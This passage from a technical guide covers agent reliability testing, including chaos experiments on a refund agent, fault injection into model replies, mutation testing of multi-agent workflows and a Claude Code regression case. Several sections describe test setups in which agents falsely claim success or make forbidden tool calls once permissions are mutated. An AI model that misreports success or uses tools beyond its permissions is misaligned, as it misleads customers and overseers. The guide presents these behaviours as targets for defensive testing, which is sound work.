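For the last row, the engineer can borrow a design from *FinalityBench* (2026), which pairs payment cases that look identical when the agent has to decide, although one payment later settles and the other fails. An agent that guesses does well on one case and badly on the other, so guessing doesn't earn a high average score for the pair.

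The team should report both the number of double payments and the share of safely completable cases that the agent finishes. Strong models can do well on both. In Li's study, when a request had never taken effect, agents completed the task in 99% of runs and caused duplicates in 0.6%. A shop can tolerate some needless handovers, so the team might allow them in up to 5% of the cases that the agent could have finished safely.

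## Running chaos experiments on the whole system

The tests so far inject faults into one run at a time. In production, the refund agent handles many customers at once and shares databases, queues and staff with the rest of the shop, so a fault can cause problems that don't appear in any single run. In *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems*, Adedeji reports a case where retry logic multiplied the load on a database by 2.4. Chaos experiments look for such effects while the whole system is running.

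### Netflix's procedure

The method comes from the streaming company Netflix. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. Because any machine might be shut down, Netflix's engineers learned to design services that keep running without it. The company later simulated the failure of an entire data-centre region.

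*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a seven-step experiment on the service that stores where a viewer stopped watching.

1. Choose a measure of normal behaviour. Netflix counts how many videos start each second, which follows a regular daily pattern.
2. Predict how the measure will hold up. If the bookmarks service fails, viewers lose their place but should still be able to start videos.
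3. Inject the fault. Every call to the bookmarks service fails for a treatment group of users.
4. Limit who and what the fault can affect. The treatment group is a random 1% of users, and another 1% serves as the control. All experiments together may affect at most 5% of a region's traffic, and they run only on weekdays from 9 to 5.
5. Set stop conditions. The platform ends the experiment by itself if it detects too much harm to customers.
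6. Observe. Netflix's main monitoring data is about five minutes old, so a separate program reports video starts every second.
7. Restore. The platform turns off the fault, sends users back to the ordinary servers and removes the temporary ones.

These experiments uncovered badly set timeouts and services that mattered more than their owners had thought. But error counts were noisy. A single device that kept failing could make a whole group look bad, so Netflix had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment. Overall counts can also hide a total failure in a small group, such as the owners of one brand of television. For a refund agent, that group might be customers who paid in a foreign currency.

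### Why uptime is not enough

The number of video starts is a good measure for Netflix because starting a video is most of what a viewer wants. The nearest equivalent for an agent, the number of completed conversations, would miss false success. AWS's guidance *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* warns of systems that look healthy in monitoring but deliver wrong results. This can happen even when every service responds, for example if another team changes a data format or an approval arrives late.

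The main measure for the refund agent could be the share of requests settled correctly within 30 minutes, judged by the payment records and the messages to the customer. The team should still track uptime, response time and cost, because a check for duplicate payments would not detect an outage. The team also needs faster warning signs, since each outcome takes up to 30 minutes to judge.

### A complete experiment for the refund agent

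This experiment tests what happens when the refund service pays late. The service guarantees that it will pay or reject each request within 15 minutes, but it reports only completed payments and doesn't recognise repeated reference numbers. After a timeout, the agent should therefore wait or hand over the case. The figures are illustrative.

| Part of the experiment | Choice |
|---|---|
| System | Two identical copies of the shop's system, each with a stand-in refund service and scripted clerks who act on a case five minutes after it opens |
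| Traffic | The same 400 cleaned refund requests, about a busy day's worth, sent to both copies between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. |
| Normal behaviour | 97% of requests settled correctly within 30 minutes |
| Fault | In one copy, half of the agent's payment requests take ten minutes to go through, while the harness stops waiting after 30 seconds |
| Prediction | No order receives two payments, and the share settled correctly is less than 5 percentage points below the control copy's |
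| Limits | Neither copy holds credentials for real payments, emails or customer accounts |
| Stop immediately | One order receives two payments, or one request reaches a real service |
| Stop on a trend | The share settled correctly is 10 points below the control's after 100 requests have reached their deadline, or the agent makes three times as many model calls per request as the control over 30 requests |
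| Stop if blind | Monitoring data is more than 60 seconds old |
| Latest end | The fault turns itself off at 5 p.m., even if the program running the experiment has crashed |

With 400 requests in each copy, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 2.4 points either way. The prediction therefore holds only if the observed drop is no more than about 2.6 points. The 10-point stop condition is looser so that a few early failures don't end the experiment. If none of the 200 late payments produces a duplicate, the true duplicate rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is too high for a shop to accept.

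The experiment continues after the fault is turned off, because late payments may still arrive. Adedeji makes a similar point, that payment systems violate the usual assumption that experiments stop cleanly. The engineer should stop sending requests, save the state of both copies, wait 15 minutes for the remaining payments and then compare every payment with its order. Before removing the copies, the engineer sends a few normal requests to confirm that the faulted copy has recovered.

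The engineer must also be able to tell injected faults from real ones. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each injected fault in the trace. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which presents 275 controlled runs for testing fault diagnosis, removes such marks before diagnosis and keeps the answers separately. A team can also hide the marks to test whether its on-call engineers could find the cause of the late payments using their usual monitoring.

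### Faults in the model's replies

An agent depends on the company that hosts its model as well as on its tools. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* presents software by Tan, Sun and colleagues that alters the provider's replies before the agent receives them. It works inside the code that sends web requests, so developers don't have to change the agent.

AgentChaos injects six basic faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut off at 30% of its length, garbled characters and a reply in the wrong format. Each can affect either the text or the tool call. The fault can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls, or with a 30% chance on each call. These options give 48 configurations, and another 17 combine faults or vary their position. According to the tool's code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the evaluation leaves out runs where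 the fault never triggered.

The project tested five agent systems with four models. The table shows how much the faults lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt on the HumanEval programming benchmark, averaged over the fault configurations.

| System | Design | Drop with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (points) | Drop with the other three models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline of five agents | 48.6 | 46.5–49.3 |
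| MAD | Agents debate | 24.2 | 17.7–19.1 |
| AutoGen | Agents converse | 19.4 | 15.4–21.4 |
| EvoMAC | Agents revise their division of work | 18.5 | 19.9–23.5 |

The project page's figures only partly support its claim that the ranking is identical for all four models and its conclusion that an agent's design determines its robustness. MapCoder lost the most with every model, by at least 24 points. But EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and more than MAD and AutoGen with each of the other models.

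The fifth system, a single agent with tools, is most like the refund agent. It lost only 0.87 points, but it was tested on a different benchmark, so its design may not explain the small loss.

Truncated replies did the most harm, more than server errors or timeouts. According to AgentChaos, this is because software recognises a server error and tries again, but a truncated reply can look valid and pass to the next agent. Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose afterwards, with 4.3% accuracy, while methods based on rules or language models correctly identified about half of all faults.

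This explanation is plausible, but truncation is more severe than it looks, because a reply cut off at 30% of its length has lost most of its content. The advantage of obvious errors also depends on a retry succeeding, and even the sturdier designs collapsed when faults affected every call.

Some harnesses treat an empty reply as a fatal error, while others continue running. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found 12 reports of empty replies in agent software, of which four ended in a crash and three in a silent error.

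Agents can sometimes recover from a bad model reply on their own. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), they recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls, for example by noticing that an intended change had not happened. They never recovered when the model repeated one token until it ran out of space, because the test environment ended the run.

Truncation can also turn an accurate message into a false claim of success. If the refund agent writes "Your $40 refund has been sent to a colleague for approval" and the reply ends after "sent", the customer will think the money is on its way. The harness should check whether the provider marked the reply as complete and request it again if not. This retry is safe as long as the harness has not run any tool call from the truncated reply.

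### Faults between agents

When several agents share a task, messages between them can also go missing or lose content. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 29,000 runs, using three models and 100 tasks that included online shopping and software repair. In the basic layout, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker passes evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.

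Of the 15,882 faults that reached their targets, 80.2% ended in task failure. The standard for success was somewhat strict, because some tasks required supporting evidence as well as the right answer. In one run, the verifier accepted a message missing three required fields, and the run counted as a failure even though its answer was correct.

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continues with no immediate sign of trouble. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault.

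| Fault in a message | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Some content missing, but the message still readable | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or deadline missed | 0% |

The results resemble AgentChaos's, since a missing message often stops the work while an incomplete one lets it continue.

A second layout added a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent, which raised task success in faulted runs from 3.3% in the basic layout to 53.0%. The faults never touched the copy of the evidence on this second route, so the gain shows the value of an intact backup. When the fault struck before the routes divided, the second route made almost no difference. In a matched comparison, switching to the second layout recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while changing the model recovered at most 4.5%.

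Zhou and colleagues then tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. The first resends missing messages and discards duplicates, which raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated. The second checks that the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't. This raised success from 55.6% to 100% when evidence was incomplete, and from 50.0% to 100% when it was about the wrong item. Neither protection recovered any of the failures that the other did, so a system needs both.

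Fetching evidence again works only if the fault doesn't also corrupt the new copy. In a smaller test, the combined protections rescued all 18 runs in the basic layout when the fault corrupted only the first message, but none when it also corrupted the replacements.

In another part of the study, every faulted run in the second layout succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent accepted incorrect evidence. The evidence check removed these errors without changing the success rate.

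In the shop, one agent might look up orders and another pay refunds. If the message between them loses the "already refunded" field, the paying agent receives a $40 request that looks valid. It should reject any message without that field and look up the order directly, because a resent message could be missing the field too.

### A copy of the system or live traffic

Basiri and colleagues at Netflix argue for experiments on live traffic because no copy reproduces everything about a large system. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a public statement of the method, also strongly prefers live traffic but requires engineers to limit the harm. Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018), in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, go further and define chaos engineering as fault injection in production. They point out that a copy is usually smaller and its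 traffic may be artificial. Live traffic is also useful for testing agents because real customers word their requests in ways that recorded requests may not cover.

Zhang and colleagues also list the risks of live experiments, including corrupted data and financial losses. *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter in an O'Reilly book on chaos engineering, notes that a test of backup power triggered the Chernobyl accident. Experimenting on a copy of the system avoids harm to customers and lets engineers record details that privacy or security rules may keep out of production logs.

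Live experiments also need a lot of traffic. One percent of Netflix's viewers is a large group, but 1% of the 10,000 monthly refunds in the earlier shop example is about three a day. At that rate, collecting the 400 requests for the late-payment experiment would take four months.

Tools whose actions can't be undone create a more serious problem. When Netflix disables bookmarks, a viewer loses her place in a film only until the experiment ends. But if a fault leads an agent to pay the wrong person, delete a file or publish a document, the harm can remain after the fault is gone. Limiting the experiment to 1% of customers reduces how many people it can hurt, but not how badly it can hurt each one. An automatic stop doesn't protect the first person harmed, because the platform reacts only after the harm has occurred.

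Netflix's scheduler does not run automated experiments that it classifies as unsafe, such as disabling a service that has no fallback. A similar rule for agents would prohibit any live fault that could lead to an irreversible action, unless code outside the model blocks that action. It would also cover faults in tools that only read data, because if a live experiment changes $40 to $46 in an order lookup, the agent may pay the extra $6.

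The shop could still slow down the order lookup for a few live customers while a person approves every payment. A safer option is to copy live requests, with personal data removed, to a test system where the agent acts only on stand-ins for real services. The normal system answers the customer. This tests the agent on current requests, although it can't show how the customer would have replied to the test agent's questions.

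### Current practice at AWS and Strands

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running experiments at least once a month, in environments separate from production. For each experiment, the team should write down which fallback ought to start, how much loss of service is acceptable and how long recovery may take. AWS says that running an experiment with such criteria "gives you a regression test". The guidance also suggests quarterly game days, when the operations team causes failures in a production-like environment to practise its response. On a game day, real staff could replace the scripted clerks in the refund experiment.

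According to AWS, running chaos experiments in a shared staging system, where teams try changes before release, reveals regressions sooner. A dedicated chaos environment keeps exploratory experiments from disrupting other teams' work. This suggests starting new experiments in the dedicated environment and moving them to staging once their effects are familiar.

Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes smaller-scale experiments. A developer adds a plugin to the agent and lists which tools should fail and how. The toolkit can combine each task with each fault and add a fault-free run for comparison. The documentation recommends starting with one faulty tool before trying several at once. It also recommends comparing token use between runs. A sharp rise suggests repeated retries, while a sharp fall suggests that the agent gives up too soon.

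Its simulated timeout cancels the tool call before the tool runs, so it can't recreate the lost reply behind the double refund.

Strands can also alter the model's final reply, for instance by making it empty or adding a confident claim of success. If a tool has failed, that claim is false, and testers can see whether the checks that run after the agent catch it. These effects never change the model's tool calls, whereas AgentChaos can.

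Three judges score how well the agent explained the failure, how much of the task it completed and how sensibly it tried to recover. The explanation and recovery scores are 0.5 when no failure occurred, so a middling score on either may mean that nothing was tested. For refunds, the developer should add a check of the payment records.

### From a surprising result to a permanent test

Suppose the late-payment experiment stops after 14 minutes because one customer has received $80. The trace shows that the agent behaved correctly. It detected the timeout, found no payment in the records, opened a case and told the customer that a colleague would look into it. Five minutes later, a clerk also found no payment and paid $40 by hand. The original $40 payment then arrived. Separate tests of the agent and the clerk's software would all pass.

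The engineer first replays that order by itself in a fresh copy to confirm the cause. If the duplicate appears again, the other 399 requests are unnecessary. The model isn't needed either, because a stored case can represent the handover. A simulated clock can shorten the ten-minute delay to seconds, as long as the clerk still acts before the late payment arrives.

The remaining fixture has one order, one pending payment and one open case. The oracle waits for the pending payment to settle and requires exactly one payment of $40. The test should fail on the current software and pass after a repair that blocks manual payments until the service's 15-minute limit has expired and the records still show no payment. In a matching test, the original request never reaches the service, and the clerk must be able to pay once the limit has expired.

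Both tests can run after every code change. The full experiment should still run monthly, because late payments may cause duplicates in other ways.

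## Mutation testing as a check on the test suite

The late-payment experiment ended with two tests of a repair that makes clerks wait 15 minutes and check the records before paying a refund by hand. Both tests pass, but they might still pass if somebody later broke the repair. Mutation testing checks for this by breaking the repair on purpose and rerunning the tests.

### One small fault at a time

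The engineer first confirms that every test passes on the original software, then runs the suite on a mutant, a copy with one small fault. Any failing test kills the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives and may point to a gap in the suite. Either way, the engineer then discards the mutant and tries a different fault.

In the first late-payment test, the clerk tries to pay at five minutes, and in the matching test only after the limit has expired. Four mutants of the repair would fare as follows:

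| Mutant | What happens in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software never blocks the clerk | The clerk pays at five minutes and the customer ends up with $80 | Killed |
| The limit is 8 minutes instead of 15 | The software still blocks the clerk at five minutes | Survives |
| The software ignores the payment records once the limit expires | The clerk never tries again in the first test, and the matching test has no payment to find | Survives |
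| The code expresses the limit as 900 seconds | Nothing changes | Equivalent |

An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. Here the score is one in three. The exact score is often unknown, because no program can recognise every equivalent mutant and people have to judge the doubtful ones.

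Both surviving mutants are serious faults. With the 8-minute limit, a clerk could pay again at 12 minutes and the original payment could arrive at 14 minutes. If the software ignores the records, a clerk who returns at 16 minutes could repeat a payment that arrived at 10 minutes.

### Why small faults might stand in for larger ones

Real bugs are often bigger than the small faults, such as one wrong number, that mutation testing introduces. The case for testing with small faults goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), where DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. They called this the coupling effect. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980), Budd, DeMillo and colleagues added the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a program written by a competent programmer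 is either correct or close to a correct one. If both ideas hold, a program that passes tests able to catch the small faults is unlikely to be wrong.

Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, in which each rule lists some conditions and the actions to take when they hold. If every rule has a different set of actions, tests that catch each change to a single condition also catch every other incorrect table with the same conditions and actions. Each condition in each rule needs at most two tests, so a table with 20 yes-or-no conditions and 10 rules needs at most 400, although the conditions have over a million combinations. The proof also assumes that exactly one rule applies to each input. When two rules share the same actions, a wrong table can pass all the tests, and Budd and colleagues gave an example.

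For ordinary software, Just (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, examined 357 real bugs in five Java programs and found that test suites that detected more mutants also detected more real bugs, even after accounting for how much code the tests ran.

A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and find more bugs because it contains more tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues compared suites of equal size in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018) and found only a weak correlation between a suite's mutation score and its detection of real faults. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest added noise to the score. Even so, the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. These results suggest that individual surviving mutants are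 more useful than the score.

Evidence from Google supports using survivors this way. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed. For 1,043 of them (70%), at least one mutant of the code survived the old tests but was killed by the tests that came with the fix. Showing developers that mutant earlier might have led them to write the missing test before the bug did any harm.

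Petrović and colleagues then inspected 50 of the other 459 bugs. Better or additional kinds of mutant might have matched 27 of them. The other 23, which included subtle configuration errors and mistakes in the specification, had no obvious matching mutant. For instance, mutation testing can check whether the shop's software enforces the 15-minute limit, but it can't reveal that the refund service sometimes takes 20 minutes.

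Mutation testing can't reveal a bug that the tests already accept as correct. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for Java code. When the models were shown correct code, those whose tests had higher mutation scores also tended to find more real bugs. But models shown faulty code sometimes wrote tests that required the faulty behaviour. A model shown a harness that blindly retries payments might write a test that requires the second request. The engineer should therefore repair the fault and check the tests against the intended behaviour before making any mutants.

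### Changing the system or changing the input

Some agent research uses "mutation" for a different technique, which changes a test's input while the system stays the same. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), for example, paraphrases questions to an agent or edits a copy of its stored memory. A failure after this may reveal a weakness in the agent. Mutation testing keeps the inputs the same and damages the system instead, so tests that still pass may reveal a weakness in the test suite.

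An agent consists of more than code. *AgentAssay* lists prompts, tool settings, the model and the context as parts to mutate. For example, an engineer could delete the refund agent's instruction to check the payment records, or give the refund tool to an agent that only looks up orders.

### Mutating a team of agents

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, tested this idea on ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A workflow defines which agents exist, which tools each may use, and which agents can hand a conversation to which others. The ten workflows had a total of 49 agents and 47 tools, and every agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

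The example is a customer-service workflow with three agents. A triage agent passes each customer to an FAQ agent, which looks up answers, or to a booking agent, which changes seats. The FAQ and booking agents each have one tool and can hand the customer back. Four restrictions stop agents from using tools that aren't theirs, so the FAQ agent can't change a seat.

Fourteen operators, each a rule for making one kind of change, produced 35 mutants of this workflow. The table shows how many mutants each operator produced and how often the best ordinary test suite caught that kind of change across all ten workflows. A suite catches a change if it detects a different task result or a different sequence of steps.

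| What the operator does | Mutants in the example | Caught across all workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a handoff | 4 | 77% |
| Sends a handoff to a different agent | 4 | 68% |
| Reverses a handoff | 0 | 86% |
| Adds a handoff | 3 | 55% |
| Removes an agent's access to a tool | 2 | 100% |
| Gives the agent a different tool instead | 2 | 96% |
| Makes a tool return errors or malformed replies | 4 | 73% |
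| Renames a tool | 2 | 100% |
| Turns a restriction into a permission | 4 | 62% |
| Turns a permission into a restriction | 2 | 97% |
| Removes a restriction | 4 | 28% |
| Removes an agent | 2 | 100% |
| Swaps two agents' instructions | 0 | 63% |
| Clears an agent's instructions | 2 | 38% |

Two operators made no mutants in the example because every handoff already ran both ways and the two specialist agents had identical instructions.

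The operators produced 1,873 mutants across the ten workflows. Kahani and Bagherzadeh kept 1,084 of them to limit the cost. They ran each relevant test three times on the original and three times on the mutant, for 29,601 agent runs in total. A mutant counted as killed if at least two of its three runs on at least one test differed from the original's usual behaviour.

They looked for three kinds of difference. A change in coordination means the agents used different tools, made different handoffs or triggered different blocked calls. A change in outcome means an agent refused or couldn't do something it had done before, or the steps came in a different order. For example, if the FAQ lookup starts returning errors, the agent may still call it but be unable to answer, which changes the outcome but not the coordination. A forbidden call means an agent successfully used a tool that the original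 workflow denied it.

### What the four test suites caught

Kahani and Bagherzadeh first listed every action a test could exercise in each workflow: reaching each agent, using each permitted tool, making each handoff and attempting each forbidden call. The ten workflows had 403 of these actions in total. A language model wrote one customer request for each action, and the four suites differed only in which requests they included.

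| Suite | What it includes | Coordination changes caught | Outcome changes caught | Forbidden calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick check | Elements within two handoffs of the first agent, and those agents' permitted tools | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task success | Reaching each agent and using one of its tools | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 10% of the elements | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
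| Reference | Every element | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The reference suite has a perfect score because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant only if at least one test from the full list killed it, and the reference suite contains the full list. For coordination changes, this rule excluded 101 of the 1,084 mutants. Some of those may be equivalent, and others may be faults that the reference suite missed. If all 1,084 counted, the suite's score would be 0.907.

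The gap between the reference suite and the others is more informative, though it partly reflects the number of tests in each suite. In the customer-service workflow, the reference suite had 13 tests, the task-success suite had five and the random suite had about one. The ordinary suites are also simple imitations of how developers test, so their scores may differ from those of suites that developers wrote for their own workflows.

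The scores for forbidden calls may be low because ordinary suites, unlike the reference suite, rarely included a request that pushed the agent to make one. If a mutant lets the FAQ agent change seats, a customer who asks about baggage still gets the right answer, and the agent only sometimes used its new ability unprompted.

For each forbidden action that matters, a team should therefore write one test in which the customer asks for exactly that action. When code outside the model enforces the restriction, an ordinary test can also send the forbidden call directly and check that the code blocks it.

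### Does removing a restriction free the tool?

The paper contradicts itself about what the mutants that remove restrictions do, and their 28% score looks like the study's most alarming result. The introduction says that removing the restriction on the FAQ agent gives it access to the forbidden booking action, and the discussion of the results attributes the low score to agents seldom using a tool that has become available. But under the paper's definitions, the tool remains unusable because the mutant removes the restriction without adding a permission.

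The results fit the definitions. None of the 126 mutants with a removed restriction led to a forbidden call, while 116 of the 126 that turned a restriction into a permission did. The 28% therefore doesn't show that the tests missed faults that made a forbidden tool usable. The evidence for that is the forbidden-call scores, which come only from mutants with such faults.

Other harnesses may allow any call that no rule forbids, and in those the same deletion would let the agent call the tool. An engineer can find out how a harness behaves by deleting the rule in a test copy and attempting the call.

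### Kills caused by chance

A test can fail on a mutant by chance, because the agent's behavior varies between runs. If an unchanged agent passes a test 80% of the time, the chance that it fails at least two of three runs is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. A majority vote over those three runs would then report a kill even though nothing had changed. With 13 such tests, assuming independent runs, the chance of at least one false kill is 76%.

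To measure the rate of false kills, the engineer can score a second batch of runs of the unchanged agent as if it were a mutant. Every "kill" in that batch is false. If the suite kills 72% of mutants but also 30% of unchanged copies, it probably detects only about 60% of the mutants. The other 12 points are chance kills, which make up 30% of the 40% it doesn't detect. Mohammadi corrects for the same problem in judges by comparing faulty runs with their clean parents.

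Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran the originals to establish their usual behaviour, but they didn't report how often a fresh batch of those runs would have counted as killed. False kills could affect their coordination and outcome scores. The outcome measure also compares the order of steps, so a mutant could count as killed for doing two harmless lookups in a different order. Their forbidden-call scores don't have this problem, because the original software blocks those calls in every run.

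Majority voting can also hide real faults. Suppose deleting the instruction to check the payment records makes the refund agent retry blindly in 10% of runs. The fault would appear in at least two of three runs only 2.8% of the time, so the mutant would nearly always survive. For a double payment or a forbidden call, one confirmed occurrence should count as a kill, and the engineer should use as many runs as the release check does. With the 59 runs calculated earlier, the suite would catch this mutant 99.8% of the time.

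### Testing the harness without a model

Mutating the harness code avoids most of this randomness, because the tests can supply fixed model replies. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten popular open-source agents, including OpenHands, OpenClaw and Kimi Code. It focused on the code that depends on what the model writes, such as code that reads a tool call or decides whether to continue after an error. This code made up about 22% of the lines on average.

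The agents' own test suites killed an average of 33.60% of the mutants in this code, ranging from 3.58% for RD-Agent to 70.94% for Kimi Code. About 38% of mutants were in code that no test ran, and about 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the fault. Kimi Code's tests ran nearly 93% of the relevant lines but still missed more than a quarter of the mutants, because a test can run a line without checking what the line does.

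The tests had some of their largest gaps in error handling. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points in this code and checked whether the tests exercised every possible result of each. The tests did so for 38% of the decisions about handling tool calls but only 18% of those about recovering from errors. A fault in how a harness responds to a timed-out refund would be in the error-recovery code.

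Kimi Code's developers built reusable stand-ins for model replies, tool calls and network services, which made it easier to set up unusual situations correctly. OpenClaw's tests also used many stand-ins, but its developers put them together case by case, and its mutation score was 53.18%. Comparing two projects can't show that the stand-ins caused the difference, but building reusable ones is a practical place for a team to start.

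Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which has a language model write tests for neglected harness code. It gives the model rules for realistic set-ups and lets it look up the definitions it needs. The generated tests raised the mutation score of all ten agents by more than any of the general test-writing tools in the comparison did.

HarnessTester also exposed 43 of 250 real past bugs when given the location of each, while the best general tools exposed two. It raised seven false alarms, some from set-ups that could not occur in the real harness. On recent versions of the agents, it found 122 bugs, 88 of them new, and developers have confirmed 69 of the new ones. In one of these bugs, the Browser Use agent removed passwords and keys from its saved history but missed any in a list inside another list.

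These results show that the missing tests mattered, but not that mutation scores predict how well an agent behaves, because a perfectly tested harness can still run a model that makes bad decisions.

### Turning a survivor into a test

An engineer can work through a surviving mutant in this order, shown here for the 8-minute limit.

1. Check whether any test ran the changed part. The first late-payment test did, because the software compared the clerk's five minutes with the limit.
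2. Look for a situation where the mutant and the original behave differently. Any attempt between 8 and 15 minutes will do.
3. Decide whether the difference matters. Here the customer could receive $80.
4. Write a test that requires the correct outcome. The clerk tries to pay at 12 minutes, the original payment arrives at 14, and the oracle requires exactly one payment of $40.
5. Confirm that the new test passes on the original and fails on the mutant. If the test involves a live model, repeat both checks enough times to rule out chance.

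The test should check that the payment is protected, without mentioning the number 8. It will then also catch a limit of 10 minutes or a clock that starts too early. The mutant that ignores the records needs another test, in which the payment arrives at 10 minutes and the clerk returns at 16 minutes.

Some mutants survive because the fixture has only one input, as most of Chronicle's did. Suppose the harness safeguard recognises a repeated refund by its order number, and a mutant instead compares the whole request, including the agent's free-text note. The two requests in the recorded incident are identical, so the mutant also catches the repeat and survives. The engineer can keep the recording and add a version in which the second request has a different note.

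A team can also use a language model to look directly for gaps in the tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a prompt that gives a model the code and its tests, with instructions to find a blind spot, design a small fault there and reason through whether each test would miss it. The team still has to run the suite, since the model may be wrong about what the tests catch.

Google shows developers surviving mutants during code review. To keep the number manageable, its system makes at most one mutant per line and reports no more than seven per file. Petrović and colleagues found that the one-per-line limit loses little, because in more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. Files with a longer history of reported mutants gained more tests and had fewer survivors in later changes, but projects chose whether to take part, so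 the study wasn't randomised.

### When to leave a survivor alone

*An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* notes that many mutants are redundant, equivalent or uninteresting. Google's system therefore skips logging code, and developers can mark a mutant as not useful. Developers sometimes refuse to write a test because the only one that would kill the mutant would be poor or even harmful.

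Agent suites have many survivors of this kind. One of *AgentAssay*'s prompt changes replaces "Summarize the document" with "Condense the document". If the summaries stay equally good, the mutant should survive, and a test that kills it would also block harmless edits to the prompt. The same applies to a mutant that makes the refund agent read the shop's policy before it reads the order.

A surviving mutant can be harder to judge when the change was a deleted instruction. If the refund agent still checks the payment records in every run without being told to, the tests may be fine and the current model may not need the instruction. The engineer can leave the instruction in place, record why the mutant survived, and rerun the mutant when the team changes the model.

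## Searching for failures in untried combinations

A mutant contains one planted fault, and most fault-injection tests also introduce one fault at a time. Combination tests target failures that occur only when several conditions hold at once, each of which may be ordinary.

### Why parts that pass alone can fail together

Each part of a system relies on assumptions about the other parts, and a test of one part usually makes the same assumptions. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which four agents make short videos. A script writer, a voice actor and a graphic designer prepare the material, and a director assembles the video and ends the run. The program's settings didn't let any agent speak twice in a row, so after announcing the video, the director couldn't send the message that would end the run, and the program got stuck in a loop.

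The parts can also belong to different companies. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the directing agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The filter and the harness might each pass their own tests and still make a blocked run look finished when combined.

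### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
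|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | The agent was forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools |
| Prompt instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit and tool call are available on later turns. With the idle-session change, when a user returned after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper and faster, and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it instead discarded all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even reasoning from the current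 turn was lost. The agent kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits and tool calls.

The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug came from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the conversation, Anthropic's model interface and the model's extended reasoning. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Even then, the first turn after the break looked normal, because the harness was meant to clear the reasoning then.

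Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One affected message queues on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later tried its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

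A regression test for this bug needs a simulated clock, an idle period of more than an hour and several turns afterwards. The oracle can check that the harness's requests include all the reasoning since the idle period. The test can use fixed model replies, and it should run with each display setting, because one setting hid the bug.

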